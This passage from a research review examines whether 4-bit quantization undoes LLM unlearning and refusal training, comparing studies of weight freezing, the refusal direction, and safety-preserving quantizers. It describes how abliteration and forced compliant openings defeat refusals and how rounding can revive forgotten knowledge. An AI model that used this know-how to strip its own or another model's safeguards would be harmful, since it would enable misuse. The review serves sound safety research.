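Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, show why small changes should normally survive even coarse rounding. Suppose unlearning raises 100 weights by 0.01 each and the rounding steps are 0.1 wide. If the weights are spread evenly across their intervals, about ten of them will cross a boundary, and each will jump by 0.1. The total change is about 1.0, just as it was before rounding. For a change δ and a step Δ, with δ smaller than Δ, the rounded change has

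average = δ, variance = Δ|δ| − δ²

With 100 weights, the total is 1.0 give or take 0.3, and with 10,000 it is 100 give or take 3. A small change survives more reliably when more weights share it, even though nine in ten of them stay where they were.

### Weights that never moved

This averaging fails if the weights that change all lie in the middle of the same rounding interval. Yuan and Yuan traced that problem to the software used for unlearning. Five of the seven public code repositories they examined store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, throughout training on a single graphics processor. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. A typical unlearning step would change a weight by at most about 0.00001, so the software rounds the result back to the starting value at every step, and the weight stays the same however long training continues.

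Representable values are closer together near zero, so weights smaller than about 0.004 can still change. In the trainer that Zhang and colleagues used, 83% of weights did not change, the same share that Mishra and Mehreen had found. About 99% of the weights that did change were below that size. A coarse quantizer erases these changes. If the largest weight in a block is 0.07, for example, a plain 4-bit quantizer rounds every weight within 0.005 of zero to zero.

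To test the explanation, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the software stored each updated weight. Stochastic rounding moves a weight at random to one of the two nearest values the format can store, and the closer value is more likely. A step one-twelfth the size of the gap between those values moves the weight across the gap about one time in twelve, so small steps add up. The table shows continuation scores on the news articles, averaged over three runs of NPO with retain training. Yuan and Yuan stopped each run early, before the models had forgotten far too much.

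| Storage during unlearning | Full precision | FP4 | GPTQ, one scale per row | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bfloat16 | 9.1 | 34.0 | 20.2 | 14.4 |
| Bfloat16 with stochastic rounding | 10.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 13.2 |
| 32-bit | 12.7 | 14.8 | 12.6 | 15.5 |
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.0 | 46.8 | 43.1 | 50.3 |

Better storage removed more than 90% of the rebound in FP4. NF4 restored only about 5 points even with ordinary storage, which is consistent with its levels being closely spaced near zero. In one run, GPTQ restored about 2 points with a separate scale for every 128 weights, compared with 10 when all the weights in a row shared one scale. Zhang and colleagues found large rebounds with GPTQ and AWQ but did not report how many weights shared a scale, so it's unclear how far their result applies to the builds that people usually download.

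Yuan and Yuan found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. After one kind of unlearning, the average probability it gave to the answers it was meant to forget was 2.2% at full precision, 62.7% in FP4 and 7.2% in NF4. Freezing can also stop unlearning from working. When they trained only four layers of the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.8, that probability fell only from 59.9% to 58.4%, so quantization had almost nothing to restore.

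The size of the updates still matters. In a small Llama model, raising the learning rate by 40% cut the rebound after FP4 quantization from 26.3 to 7.4 points, although nearly all the weights that changed were still close to zero.

### Results that do not fit

*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix the problem and presents its standard unlearning results as further evidence that quantization undoes unlearning, but its table shows almost no rebound, which amounts to a failed replication. On the books data, both versions of gradient ascent with a safeguard scored zero on continuation at full precision and at 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues had measured 17.9 and 75.6 at 4 bits for the same two methods. Several of the other models had barely forgotten the text at full precision, so they can't show whether forgetting survives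 quantization.

*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) reports a rebound under a different procedure. Khan and Sohel trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make Llama-3-8B forget facts about invented authors, and then simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter. When the unlearning method was gradient ascent, rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten facts from 2.8% to 26.2%. But when they merged the adapter into the model and quantized the result to NF4, the facts didn't return. Their claim that 8-bit rounding is harmless is also doubtful, because accuracy on the forgotten facts fell to exactly zero at 8 bits for every method, including one that had left it at 63.6% before rounding. That looks more like a broken model or a faulty test than successful forgetting.

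The evidence that unlearned knowledge returns is weakest for hazardous knowledge, where a return would matter most for safety. Yuan and Yuan tested a 7-billion-weight model on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for attacks. After unlearning, its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 34.0% at full precision and 33.4% after quantization. *KUDA* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method, also found no recovery of hazardous knowledge at 8 or 4 bits. The largest rebounds appear in tests of whether a model can recite a text or answer questions about it.

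### Remedies and their costs

Zhang and colleagues proposed making larger changes to fewer weights. Their method, SURE, finds the parts of the model most involved in producing the unwanted text and trains only those, at ten times the usual learning rate. In tests on the books, SURE cut the 4-bit continuation score from 66.0 to 0.0 for NPO with retain training, and from 75.6 to 16.4 for gradient ascent with the prediction penalty. For NPO with retain training, the 4-bit score on knowledge the model was meant to keep also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. For gradient ascent with retain training, the score on a general trivia test dropped from 6.7 to zero even at full precision.

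The higher learning rate may contribute more to SURE's success than its choice of which weights to train. In a one-billion-weight model, Yuan and Yuan found that SURE failed at the usual learning rate because 92% of the weights it had selected stayed frozen. SURE worked at three times that rate, but training all the weights at the same rate removed more of the targeted knowledge and preserved more of the rest. Stochastic rounding also requires developers to retune the training, because it can make a model forget too much if the learning rate is left unchanged.

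Adapters can also concentrate the change. Abitante and colleagues trained them at a high learning rate and merged them into the model before quantizing. On the books, using NPO with retain training, adapters lowered the 4-bit model's continuation score from 41.2 to 20.3 and raised its score on knowledge to be kept from 50.2 to 58.1. With the prediction penalty in place of retain training, adapters increased forgetting but lowered the score on kept knowledge from 48.5 to 42.0. Little knowledge returned when their ordinary models were quantized, so these results are better evidence that adapters improve unlearning than that they improve resistance to rounding.

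Two methods that build quantization into the training objective have done less well. Mishra and Mehreen added a term that pushes the model's outputs away from the original's. At best, the term lowered the 4-bit continuation score from 24.4 to 24.2, and most settings made the score worse. Khan and Sohel trained against simulated 4-bit rounding and kept accuracy on the forgotten facts below 5%. But accuracy on the facts to be kept was also below 5%, compared with about 52% under gradient ascent, so the unlearning wasn't selective.

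Some newer unlearning methods lose less of their effect under quantization. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a continuation score of 5.8 on the news articles at 4 bits, up from 1.1 at full precision but well below the 20.1 of a quantized model that never saw them. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), accuracy on hazardous questions rose only from 24.4% to 25.4% when the unlearned model was converted to 8 bits. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) restricts training to selected layers and counts how many weights move by at least half a 4-bit step. This count can underestimate how much of the change survives, because a change spread over many weights can survive even if few move that far.

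### Does the same thing happen to refusal training?

Refusal training may also be a small change to a model that already knows how to answer, so rounding might undo it in the same way. Two experiments show that this can happen. In one, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to answer "I do not know the answer" to questions about certain famous people. The training lowered its score on those questions from 76.4 to 25.7, and quantizing the model to 4 bits raised the score to 47.3.

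Yuan and Yuan tested refusals of harmful requests more directly by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on 400 unsafe requests paired with a standard refusal and 400 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. With ordinary bfloat16 storage, the model refused 99.0% of new unsafe requests at full precision, 96.7% in NF4, 85.7% in MXFP4 and 48.3% in FP4. With stochastic rounding, the rate stayed at 99% or above in all three formats. However, the model had learned a crude rule, since at full precision it also refused 98% of the safe but alarming-sounding XSTest prompts. That rate fell to 28% in FP4. The experiment shows that rounding can erase a recently learned refusal phrase, but learning such a phrase is a much narrower change than the safety training of a released chat model.

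The results on refusal are mixed, and some models, such as Kaya's Llama-3.2-3B, became more cautious at 4 bits. This doesn't fit the idea that rounding generally undoes refusal training, which would make quantized chat models comply with more harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones, as they did before that training.

How developers store weights during training may explain part of the difference. Standard mixed-precision training keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, which lets small updates accumulate across the whole model. Refusals trained this way should mostly survive 4-bit rounding, by the averaging argument above. Refusals are more at risk when someone adds them to an open model through brief fine-tuning in pure bfloat16 and then distributes the model in a format with wide gaps near zero, such as FP4.

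## What changes inside the model

Kaya's controls show that particular rounding errors can shift refusal, but not which parts of the model are responsible. Work on full-precision models suggests three reasons refusal might break before general ability does. Refusal may depend on the first few tokens of a reply, on a single direction in the model's activations, or on a small share of the weights. Each explanation predicts a different kind of damage in a quantized model.

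### The first few tokens

A model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A refusal is by far the most likely continuation after "I cannot", but it is much less likely after "Sure, here is". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that standard safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply and has much less effect on later ones. If so, a rounding error that changes one early token could turn a refusal into compliance, or the reverse, without affecting the model's other abilities.

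Kaya varied how many tokens of a compliant reply the models received before continuing it. The table shows the share of replies the judge model labelled harmful, first at full precision and then in the default 4-bit build.

| Model | No forced tokens | Two | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.6% → 4.3% | 10.9% → 17.6% | 18.0% → 24.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.4% → 4.4% | 29.0% → 29.4% | 30.6% → 30.6% |
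| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% → 0.5% | 3.2% → 4.3% | 10.5% → 8.9% |

The full-precision figures support the idea that the opening matters most. In Llama-3.2-3B, two forced tokens raised the share of harmful replies by more than 22 points, and six more added less than 2. Qwen3-4B withstood more forced tokens, so the depth of safety training differs between models. Developers can also increase that depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the reply, although the experiment did not involve quantization.

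The 4-bit results fit this explanation less well. If rounding affected only the choice of opening, the original model and the 4-bit build should behave alike once both have the same opening. They did for Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreaks, but the gap in Qwen2.5-3B remained after eight forced tokens. Rounding must therefore also affect whether Qwen2.5-3B continues a harmful reply it has already begun. A shallow refusal also predicts only that small errors can shift a build's behaviour, not which way it will shift.

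Across 45 builds in Kadadekar's audit, those that lost more refusals tended to have more varied refusal openings, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two changes. Part of this correlation may arise because the keyword search used to detect refusals misses those in unfamiliar wording.

### One direction in the activations

At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activation. In Llama-2-7B the list has 4,096 entries, which makes it a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and subtracted:

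*r* = average over harmful prompts − average over harmless prompts

The refusal direction points from the typical harmless prompt towards the typical harmful one. When Arditi and colleagues removed this direction from the activations, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. The "abliterated" models in earlier sections are copies with this direction removed.

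Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports different directions for eleven kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them had much the same effect. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal in place.

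Quantization could damage this mechanism in two ways. It could rotate the direction, so that it no longer matches the one the later layers respond to. Or it could leave the direction unchanged but shift the activations along it, towards the harmless side.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that quantization barely changed the refusal direction. They recomputed the direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in LLM.int8() and AWQ builds of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Its cosine similarity with the original direction was between 0.99 and 0.996 in all four builds. In pruned models, where compression sets some weights to zero, the similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. They conclude that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because quantization preserves the original direction.

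The experiment gives little support for that conclusion, because Chhabra and Khalili measured attack success in the pruned models but not in the quantized ones. Even among the pruned models, a better-preserved direction did not mean a safer model. One pruning method left Llama-3-8B with a cosine of 0.90 when it used ordinary instructions as sample text, and 0.73 when it used harmful requests with refusals. The version with the higher cosine complied more often in all four attack tests. The paper also reports 50% compression for every method. If that includes AWQ, the AWQ models had 8 bits per weight instead of the usual 4.

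Kadadekar compared the refusal direction in eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds with that in their baselines and found cosines above 0.97 in every case, even for the build whose refusal rate fell by 68 points on a keyword count. The refusal rates, unlike the cosines, compare builds and baselines run in different software. If that difference caused part of the fall, it is less surprising that the direction barely changed.

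Cosines this high are also hard to read without knowing how far two estimates from the same model would differ by chance. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives the expected cosine between directions computed from two halves of one prompt set:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = *n*ρ²/*d*

Here *n* is the number of prompts of each kind and *d* the number of dimensions. The separation ρ is the distance between the two averages, divided by the typical spread of the activations in one dimension. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 256 prompts of each kind, the expected cosine was between 0.978 and 0.994 depending on the layer, and the measured values were within 0.001 of the expected ones.

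Chhabra and Khalili's set-up gives *n* as 128, so their cosine of 0.996 can be evaluated, although Varshney argues that it cannot because they do not report *n*. With *n* = 128 and Varshney's largest measured separation carried over to 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives 0.967 or 0.987, depending on how the separation grows with model size. All four of Chhabra and Khalili's cosines are higher than both values, so the finding that the direction barely turned in those builds stands.

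Varshney detected a turn in the refusal direction at 4 bits. In simulated builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine with the original direction was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647, an angle of about 15 degrees, at 4 bits. Part of that angle is estimation noise, since directions estimated from two halves of the prompt set, both run through the 4-bit model, had a cosine of 0.9803. Removing the original direction still suppressed much of the quantized models' refusal at every precision. It is unknown whether a turn of this size changes refusal by itself. Varshney generated 45,000 replies to study how well the direction transfers but withheld the rates because nobody had checked the keyword labels against human ones.

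### Movement along an unchanged direction

A direction can survive perfectly while behaviour changes. Suppose quantization adds the same displacement δ to every activation. The new direction is then

(harmful average + δ) − (harmless average + δ) = harmful average − harmless average

The displacement cancels, so the cosine is exactly 1. But every prompt has moved, and some may have crossed the point where the model switches between refusing and complying.

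Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's position along the refusal direction (its projection) exceeds 5. A plain harmful request sits at 10, a jailbreak at 5.5 and a harmless question at 2. If quantization lowers all three by 0.8, the model still refuses the plain request, now at 9.2, but complies with the jailbreak, now at 4.7. Neither a test set of plain requests nor the cosine would reveal this change.

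Real models have no such sharp cut-off on one number, but answer changes do concentrate where the original model's top choices were nearly tied. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Q4_K_M quantization of the larger decision model (27 billion weights) changed only 4 of the 19,233 answers that the original gave with at least 90% confidence.

Kaya looked for this kind of movement by recording each prompt's projection onto the original model's refusal direction just before the model continued the reply. A positive number in the table means movement towards refusal. The units differ between models, so the numbers can only be compared within a model.

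| Model and setting | Build | Movement | Shift in compliance, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Default 4-bit | −0.80 | +6.2 |
| | Mirror image of the error | +0.13 | −3.0 |
| | Double the error | −2.16 | +10.7 |
| | MXFP4 | −0.61 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, jailbreaks | Default 4-bit | −1.42 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks | Default 4-bit | +0.13 | −10.3 |
| | Mirror image of the error | −0.13 | +3.7 |
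| | Double the error | −0.33 | −17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, forced start | Default 4-bit | +0.11 | 0.0 |

In the default builds, the projection moved as predicted. It moved away from refusal in Qwen2.5-3B, which complied more often, and slightly towards refusal in Llama-3.2-3B, which complied less often. In the mirror images, it moved the other way. Other results did not fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-3B's projection moved furthest from refusal on jailbreaks, where its compliance did not clearly change. MXFP4 and one version with Gaussian noise moved that model's projection nearly as far as the default build did, without making it more compliant. Doubling the error in Llama-3.2-3B reduced compliance the most but moved the projection towards compliance.

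Across all the builds, the rank correlation between movement and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B (15 builds, p = 0.10) and −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B (14 builds, p = 0.047). Both have the predicted sign, but neither is strong enough to identify the builds that shifted.

One reason, suggested by the mirror image, is that roughly two-fifths of Qwen2.5-3B's movement of −0.80 may be a general response to disturbance. When the movement is split in the same way as the behavioural shifts, −0.47 of it reverses with the error and −0.34 does not. A general response would explain why Gaussian noise also lowers the projection. Averaging over prompts also hides which prompts account for the movement. The average can fall a long way because of requests that the model refuses firmly in either build.

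### A small share of the weights

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety depends on a sparse set of a model's components. If so, rounding errors in those few components could weaken refusal while leaving general ability, which draws on the rest of the model, almost intact.

Researchers usually look for these components among neurons, units within a layer that each have their own weights and respond to particular patterns in the input. *SEAL* (2026), a paper on safety training for models made of many sub-networks, measures how much more strongly each neuron responds to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. It counts a neuron as safety-critical if the size of this difference is more than two standard deviations above the average, and finds that about 3% qualify. But this cut-off would select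 a few per cent of almost any population, so the 3% figure alone is weak evidence that safety is concentrated in a few neurons.

Kadadekar took the 5% of neurons in each layer that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts, and compared their rounding errors with those of the other neurons. Across the AWQ and GPTQ builds, the safety-associated neurons had 1.39 times as much error. The difference is far larger than chance would produce, but it was about the same in the builds Kadadekar classed as dangerous as in the others (p = 0.98). It may also have little to do with safety, because neurons that respond strongly to anything may have larger weights, and blocks with larger weights get coarser rounding steps. Repeating the measurement with neurons that separate, say, cooking questions from sports questions would show whether the extra error is specific to safety.

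A more direct test is to damage one part of a model and then read its replies. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) does this with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Quantizing the cache to 3 bits, one layer at a time, damaged refusal most at or near the first layer in the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models, at layers 12 and 14 in Phi-3.5 and Mistral-Small, and at layer 31 in Yi. In Mixtral-8x7B, 19 of the 32 layers each flipped more than 10% of refusals when their cache was quantized, and no layer stood out. Safety therefore seems concentrated in particular layers in some models and spread across many in others. Quantizing the weights may do the most damage at different layers, because the errors enter the computation at a different point.

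### Recognising danger and acting on it

*Silent Alarm* tests whether quantized models still represent a dangerous request as dangerous before they begin to answer. For each layer, the method takes the activation at the last token before the reply and estimates which 100 vocabulary tokens it makes most available for later text. It then counts how many of these tokens are on a fixed list of 170 safety words, such as "illegal" and "cannot". The recognition score is the AUROC for separating dangerous prompts from safe ones using this count, where 0.5 is chance.

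The dangerous set had 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of forbidden requests, and the safe set had 320 harmless prompts with alarming wording. A separate grader scored the models' replies to the dangerous prompts.

| Model | Recognition, 16 bits | Recognition, NF4 | Harmful replies, 16 bits | Harmful replies, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
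| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, abliterated | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |

At 8 bits, no recognition score changed by more than 0.011. At 4 bits, only Qwen3-1.7B's score dropped markedly, and its share of harmful replies fell slightly. Measured the same way, words of compliance, such as "sure" and "step", shifted towards dangerous prompts in all six models. *Silent Alarm* calls this shift the main vulnerability of quantized models, but harmful replies did not increase in any of the six. Compliance words also appear in polite refusals. In Gemma 2 9B, they were already more common on dangerous prompts at full precision, although the model refused 95.8% of those prompts.

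The paper's account of the abliterated model is also doubtful. It proposes that 4-bit rounding erases part of the edit that removed refusal, just as rounding can undo unlearning. It reports that refusals returned, but the measured refusal rate was 0% before and after rounding, and the drop in harmful replies amounts to about 9 of 313 prompts. The average number of safety words on dangerous prompts fell from 18.5 to 15.2. The recognition score rose because safety words became even rarer on safe prompts.

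Any measure based on ranking can miss a change that affects all prompts alike. In a simulation, Varshney shifted every score by the same amount. The ranking measure stayed at 0.80, while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 74% to 55%. Something similar may have happened in the 4-bit Qwen3-4B. Its safety words fell from 442 to 364 per dangerous prompt and from 72 to 55 per safe one, a loss of about a fifth on both sets, but its recognition score hardly changed.

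Recognising a harmful request doesn't determine how a model replies. The version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training had one of the highest recognition scores but also the second-highest share of harmful replies. Its developers had trained it to offer safe alternatives instead of plain refusals, and the grader may have mistaken some of those alternatives for harmful help.

### Internal measures as a substitute for reading replies

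An internal measure could replace a behavioural test if it separated builds that keep their refusals from builds that lose them. Kadadekar tried four measures: the refusal direction, the neuron errors, the spread of the model's probabilities over its first token, and the drift in its confidence. None separated the dangerous builds from the rest. However, Kadadekar rejected nine of the eleven quantized builds after testing their safety directly. The comparison therefore included only two sound quantized builds, and it is weak evidence about whether these measures could recognise a build that keeps its refusals.

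Kaya's projections had a fairer test, with shifted and unshifted builds of the same model, and they could not tell them apart reliably.

Decision margins look more promising because they measure the choice itself. For a small decision model, *Sirius-Tiamat* fitted the change in margins on half of the test items and predicted the flip rate on the other half to within 1.3 points at every bit width. Refusal in a chat model is harder to predict because it unfolds over several tokens, and Razan and Shivam's noise model predicted too few flips even for the first token. Fitting the change in margins also requires running the quantized build on sample prompts, and generating the replies as well takes little extra work.

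No internal measure can yet replace testing the quantized model's replies. But the original model's margins can make that testing more sensitive, because they show which prompts are close to a tie before anyone quantizes it.

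## Quantization methods designed to preserve safety

Ordinary quantization methods try to preserve a model's outputs in general, without giving refusals special treatment. Developers can try to protect refusals at three points. Before quantization, extra training can make refusals less sensitive to changes in the weights. During quantization, developers can choose scales and rounding to preserve safety as well as accuracy. Afterwards, more training can repair the quantized model. Most of the evidence comes from papers that propose these methods. The papers use different models, prompts and measures of success, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods.

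### Before: training for weights that will change

Liu and colleagues, who compared 4-bit quantization with random noise in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also tried to make the model withstand both.

1. They gave the model 100 steps of ordinary safety training on 800 examples.
2. They disturbed one layer at a time, with noise and then by quantizing it, and selected the four layers where this most increased the loss on safety examples.
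3. They refined those layers for ten steps with zeroth-order optimization, which tries out slightly altered weights instead of computing an exact gradient.

For weights θ, loss *f*, a random direction *v* and a small number β, the third step estimates the slope as

*g* = *v* × [*f*(θ + β*v*) − *f*(θ − β*v*)] / 2β

and moves the weights against *g*. Over many random directions, this lowers the average loss in a small region around the weights, not only at the weights themselves. The hope is that a quantized copy, which lies a short distance away, will then behave safely too.

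The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, except for the last column, which shows the average accuracy of the version with 4-bit weights on 11 general tasks.

| Stage | Full precision | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% | 65.3% |
| Ordinary safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% | 62.7% |
| Then refinement of all layers | 6.7% | 6.7% | 14.0% | 63.0% |
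| Then refinement of selected layers | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% | 62.2% |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement. With 4-bit weights, the paper's main proposal of refining the selected layers left this rate at 9.0%, although it lowered two other measures by 1 and 4 points. Refining all layers lowered the rate to 6.7%. The published rates are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, which would make the difference seven prompts.

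Even this small gain may not come from greater robustness. When Liu and colleagues added strong random noise to the weights instead of quantizing them, refining all layers changed none of the three attack success rates. If refinement had made the model robust to weight changes in general, those rates should have fallen too. The refinement may just have pushed some weights across rounding boundaries and so changed some replies, as any tiny update can.

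The original Qwen2-7B-Instruct complied with 29.7% of the requests at full precision and 27.7% with 4-bit weights, so quantization had not weakened its safety behaviour. Safety training cut the 4-bit rate to 8.7%, and refinement cut it to 7.7%. The training took 19 minutes and the refinement took two and a half. The training also raised Llama's full-precision perplexity from 8.3 to 9.4, a larger increase than 4-bit weights had caused in the original Llama model.

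### During: a different goal for the quantizer

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, changed what the quantizer optimizes. They started from OSTQuant, an existing method that rotates and rescales weights before rounding them. For a layer that multiplies weights *W* by activations *X*, it relies on the identity

*WX* = (*WT*)(*T*⁻¹*X*)

Any invertible *T* leaves the full-precision output unchanged, but some choices make both factors easier to round. Wee and colleagues chose *T* by running 128 samples of Wikipedia text through the chat model and through its base model, the version before chat and safety training. They then minimized

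loss = KL(chat ‖ quantized) − 0.75 × KL(base ‖ quantized)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term pulls the build towards the chat model on the 500 tokens that the chat model finds most likely. The second pushes it away from the base model on the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two. GPTQ then does the rounding.

The tests used 4 bits for both weights and activations, which is harsher than the weight-only quantization used in most downloadable builds. Scores are percentages of correct answers on SafetyBench.

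| Model | Full precision | GPTQ alone | OSTQuant | With the safety term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 36.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 35.7 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 36.9 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

Using a better general-purpose quantizer helped far more than adding the safety term. GPTQ alone had severely degraded these models, with perplexities from 61 to over 5,000. In Llama-3.1-8B, OSTQuant recovered 21 points and the safety term another 2.6. Part of that 2.6 may come from choosing the best setting on the test, since the neighbouring strength settings, 0.5 and 1, scored 58.1 and 59.0.

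SafetyBench scores are weak evidence about refusal, since the abliterated Llama in the audit by Kharinaev and colleagues scored as well as the original. Wee and colleagues also tested Qwen2-7B on AdvBench and report that their quantized version resisted harmful requests better than the others.

The push could have an unwanted effect. If the loss covers the whole vocabulary, each token contributes

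−(*p*<sub>chat</sub> − 0.75 *p*<sub>base</sub>) × log *p*<sub>quantized</sub>

Suppose a token has a probability of 10% in the chat model and 40% in the base model. The bracket is then −0.2, and the token's contribution to the loss keeps falling as its probability in the quantized model approaches zero. Making the token rarer than it is in the chat model therefore lowers the loss. By the same argument, the version with equal weights has no minimum, although Wee and colleagues state that it reaches one when the quantized model matches the chat model exactly. In their test of that version, perplexity rose above 69,000. Restricting the push to 500 tokens kept the optimization stable, but the quantized model may still exaggerate what chat training changed, including any tendency to refuse harmless requests.

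The method took only 26 minutes on one graphics processor for Llama-2-7B, compared with 22 for OSTQuant. It needs no safety data, but it does need the base model, which some developers don't publish. Average accuracy on general tasks was 0.2 points higher than with OSTQuant for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.1 points lower for Llama-2-7B.

### Using quantization to undo harmful fine-tuning

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) also adds a safety goal to the quantizer, but to repair damage done before quantization. Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task can weaken its refusals, especially if the training data contains harmful examples.

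1. At each layer of the original chat model, they train a linear classifier to separate the activations of harmful and harmless prompts.
2. Someone fine-tunes the model as usual.
3. They quantize the result layer by layer, using 50 harmless and 150 harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, they adjust the scaling and clipping of the weights to reproduce each layer's output. On harmful prompts, they adjust them to move the activations further onto the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, where the original model tended to refuse.

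After fine-tuning on data in which one in ten examples was harmful, Llama-2-7B-Chat carried out 44.2% of AdvBench requests, compared with 8.7% for the 8-bit build made with this method. The rate fell from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma 2 9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 0.5 to 2.3 points.

The method was less effective at lower precision. With 4-bit weights, Llama-2-7B-Chat carried out 13.6% of the requests. When the activations were also 4-bit, it carried out only 2.9%, but Tan and colleagues call this low rate meaningless because the replies were incoherent. Knowledge accuracy also fell from 48.3% to 28.4%, which is close to guessing.

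Repairing a model with seven billion weights took about 40 minutes on a consumer graphics card. This makes the method attractive to a company that fine-tunes a model and plans to quantize it anyway. The result offers little evidence about preventing damage from quantization, because the harmful behaviour was already present at full precision.

### After: repairing a finished build

*Q-resafe*, the repair method of Chen and colleagues, trains a quantized model to prefer its original's replies to its own.

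1. Both models answer the same prompts. The original's reply counts as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected, so nobody has to label them.
2. Each weight gets a score, the size of the weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. By default, the method selects the top 60% of weights.
3. Direct preference optimization, a standard training method, adjusts the selected weights through a small adapter. The method rounds the adapter to the build's own format and adds it to the quantized weights.

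The training loss for a preferred reply *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected reply *y*<sub>l</sub> is

−log σ(β log[π(*y*<sub>w</sub>)/π₀(*y*<sub>w</sub>)] − β log[π(*y*<sub>l</sub>)/π₀(*y*<sub>l</sub>)])

where π is the probability under the build being repaired, π₀ the probability before the repair, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

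After the repair, the 4-bit QLoRA build of Llama-2-7B-Chat carried out 2.4% of AdvBench instructions, down from 42.3%, compared with 0.3% for the original model. The LLM-QAT build's share fell from 16.9% to 1.6%. Repaired builds of Gemma-7B-Instruct reached 10.1%, close to the original's 9.2%. At 2 bits, a repaired Llama still carried out 12.4% of the instructions.

Chen and colleagues change only selected weights, because they expect that changing as few as possible will protect the model's general ability. Their results don't support that reasoning. MT-Bench, in the table below, rates the helpfulness of replies from 1 to 10.

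| Share of weights updated | AdvBench instructions carried out | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

Helpfulness rose with the number of weights updated, and a safe result required changing most of them. Ordinary preference training, without selecting which weights to update, also reduced the rates to between 1.5% and 2.4%, in 3.8 to 9.6 GPU hours. So the preference training is what restores safety, and selecting weights mainly saves time.

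Much of the damage that Q-resafe repairs also seems to come from fine-tuning, not rounding. In an appendix, the full-precision Llama carried out 50.0% of the instructions after training on the same ten harmful examples, compared with 77.4% for AQLM and 85.3% for QLoRA. The main results lack this comparison, and the paper gives no full-precision figure for training on the ordinary examples.

For AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues instead made the repair by keeping the selected weights at 16 bits and quantizing the rest to 4. At a sampling temperature of 0.95, the original Llama complied 29.8% of the time, the AWQ build 37.1% and the repaired build 30.6%. (Their text gives 42.4% for AWQ at this temperature, but the detailed table lists that figure under another sampling setting.) If the default share of 60% applies here too, the repaired build averages 11.2 bits per weight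 and is larger than an ordinary 8-bit build.

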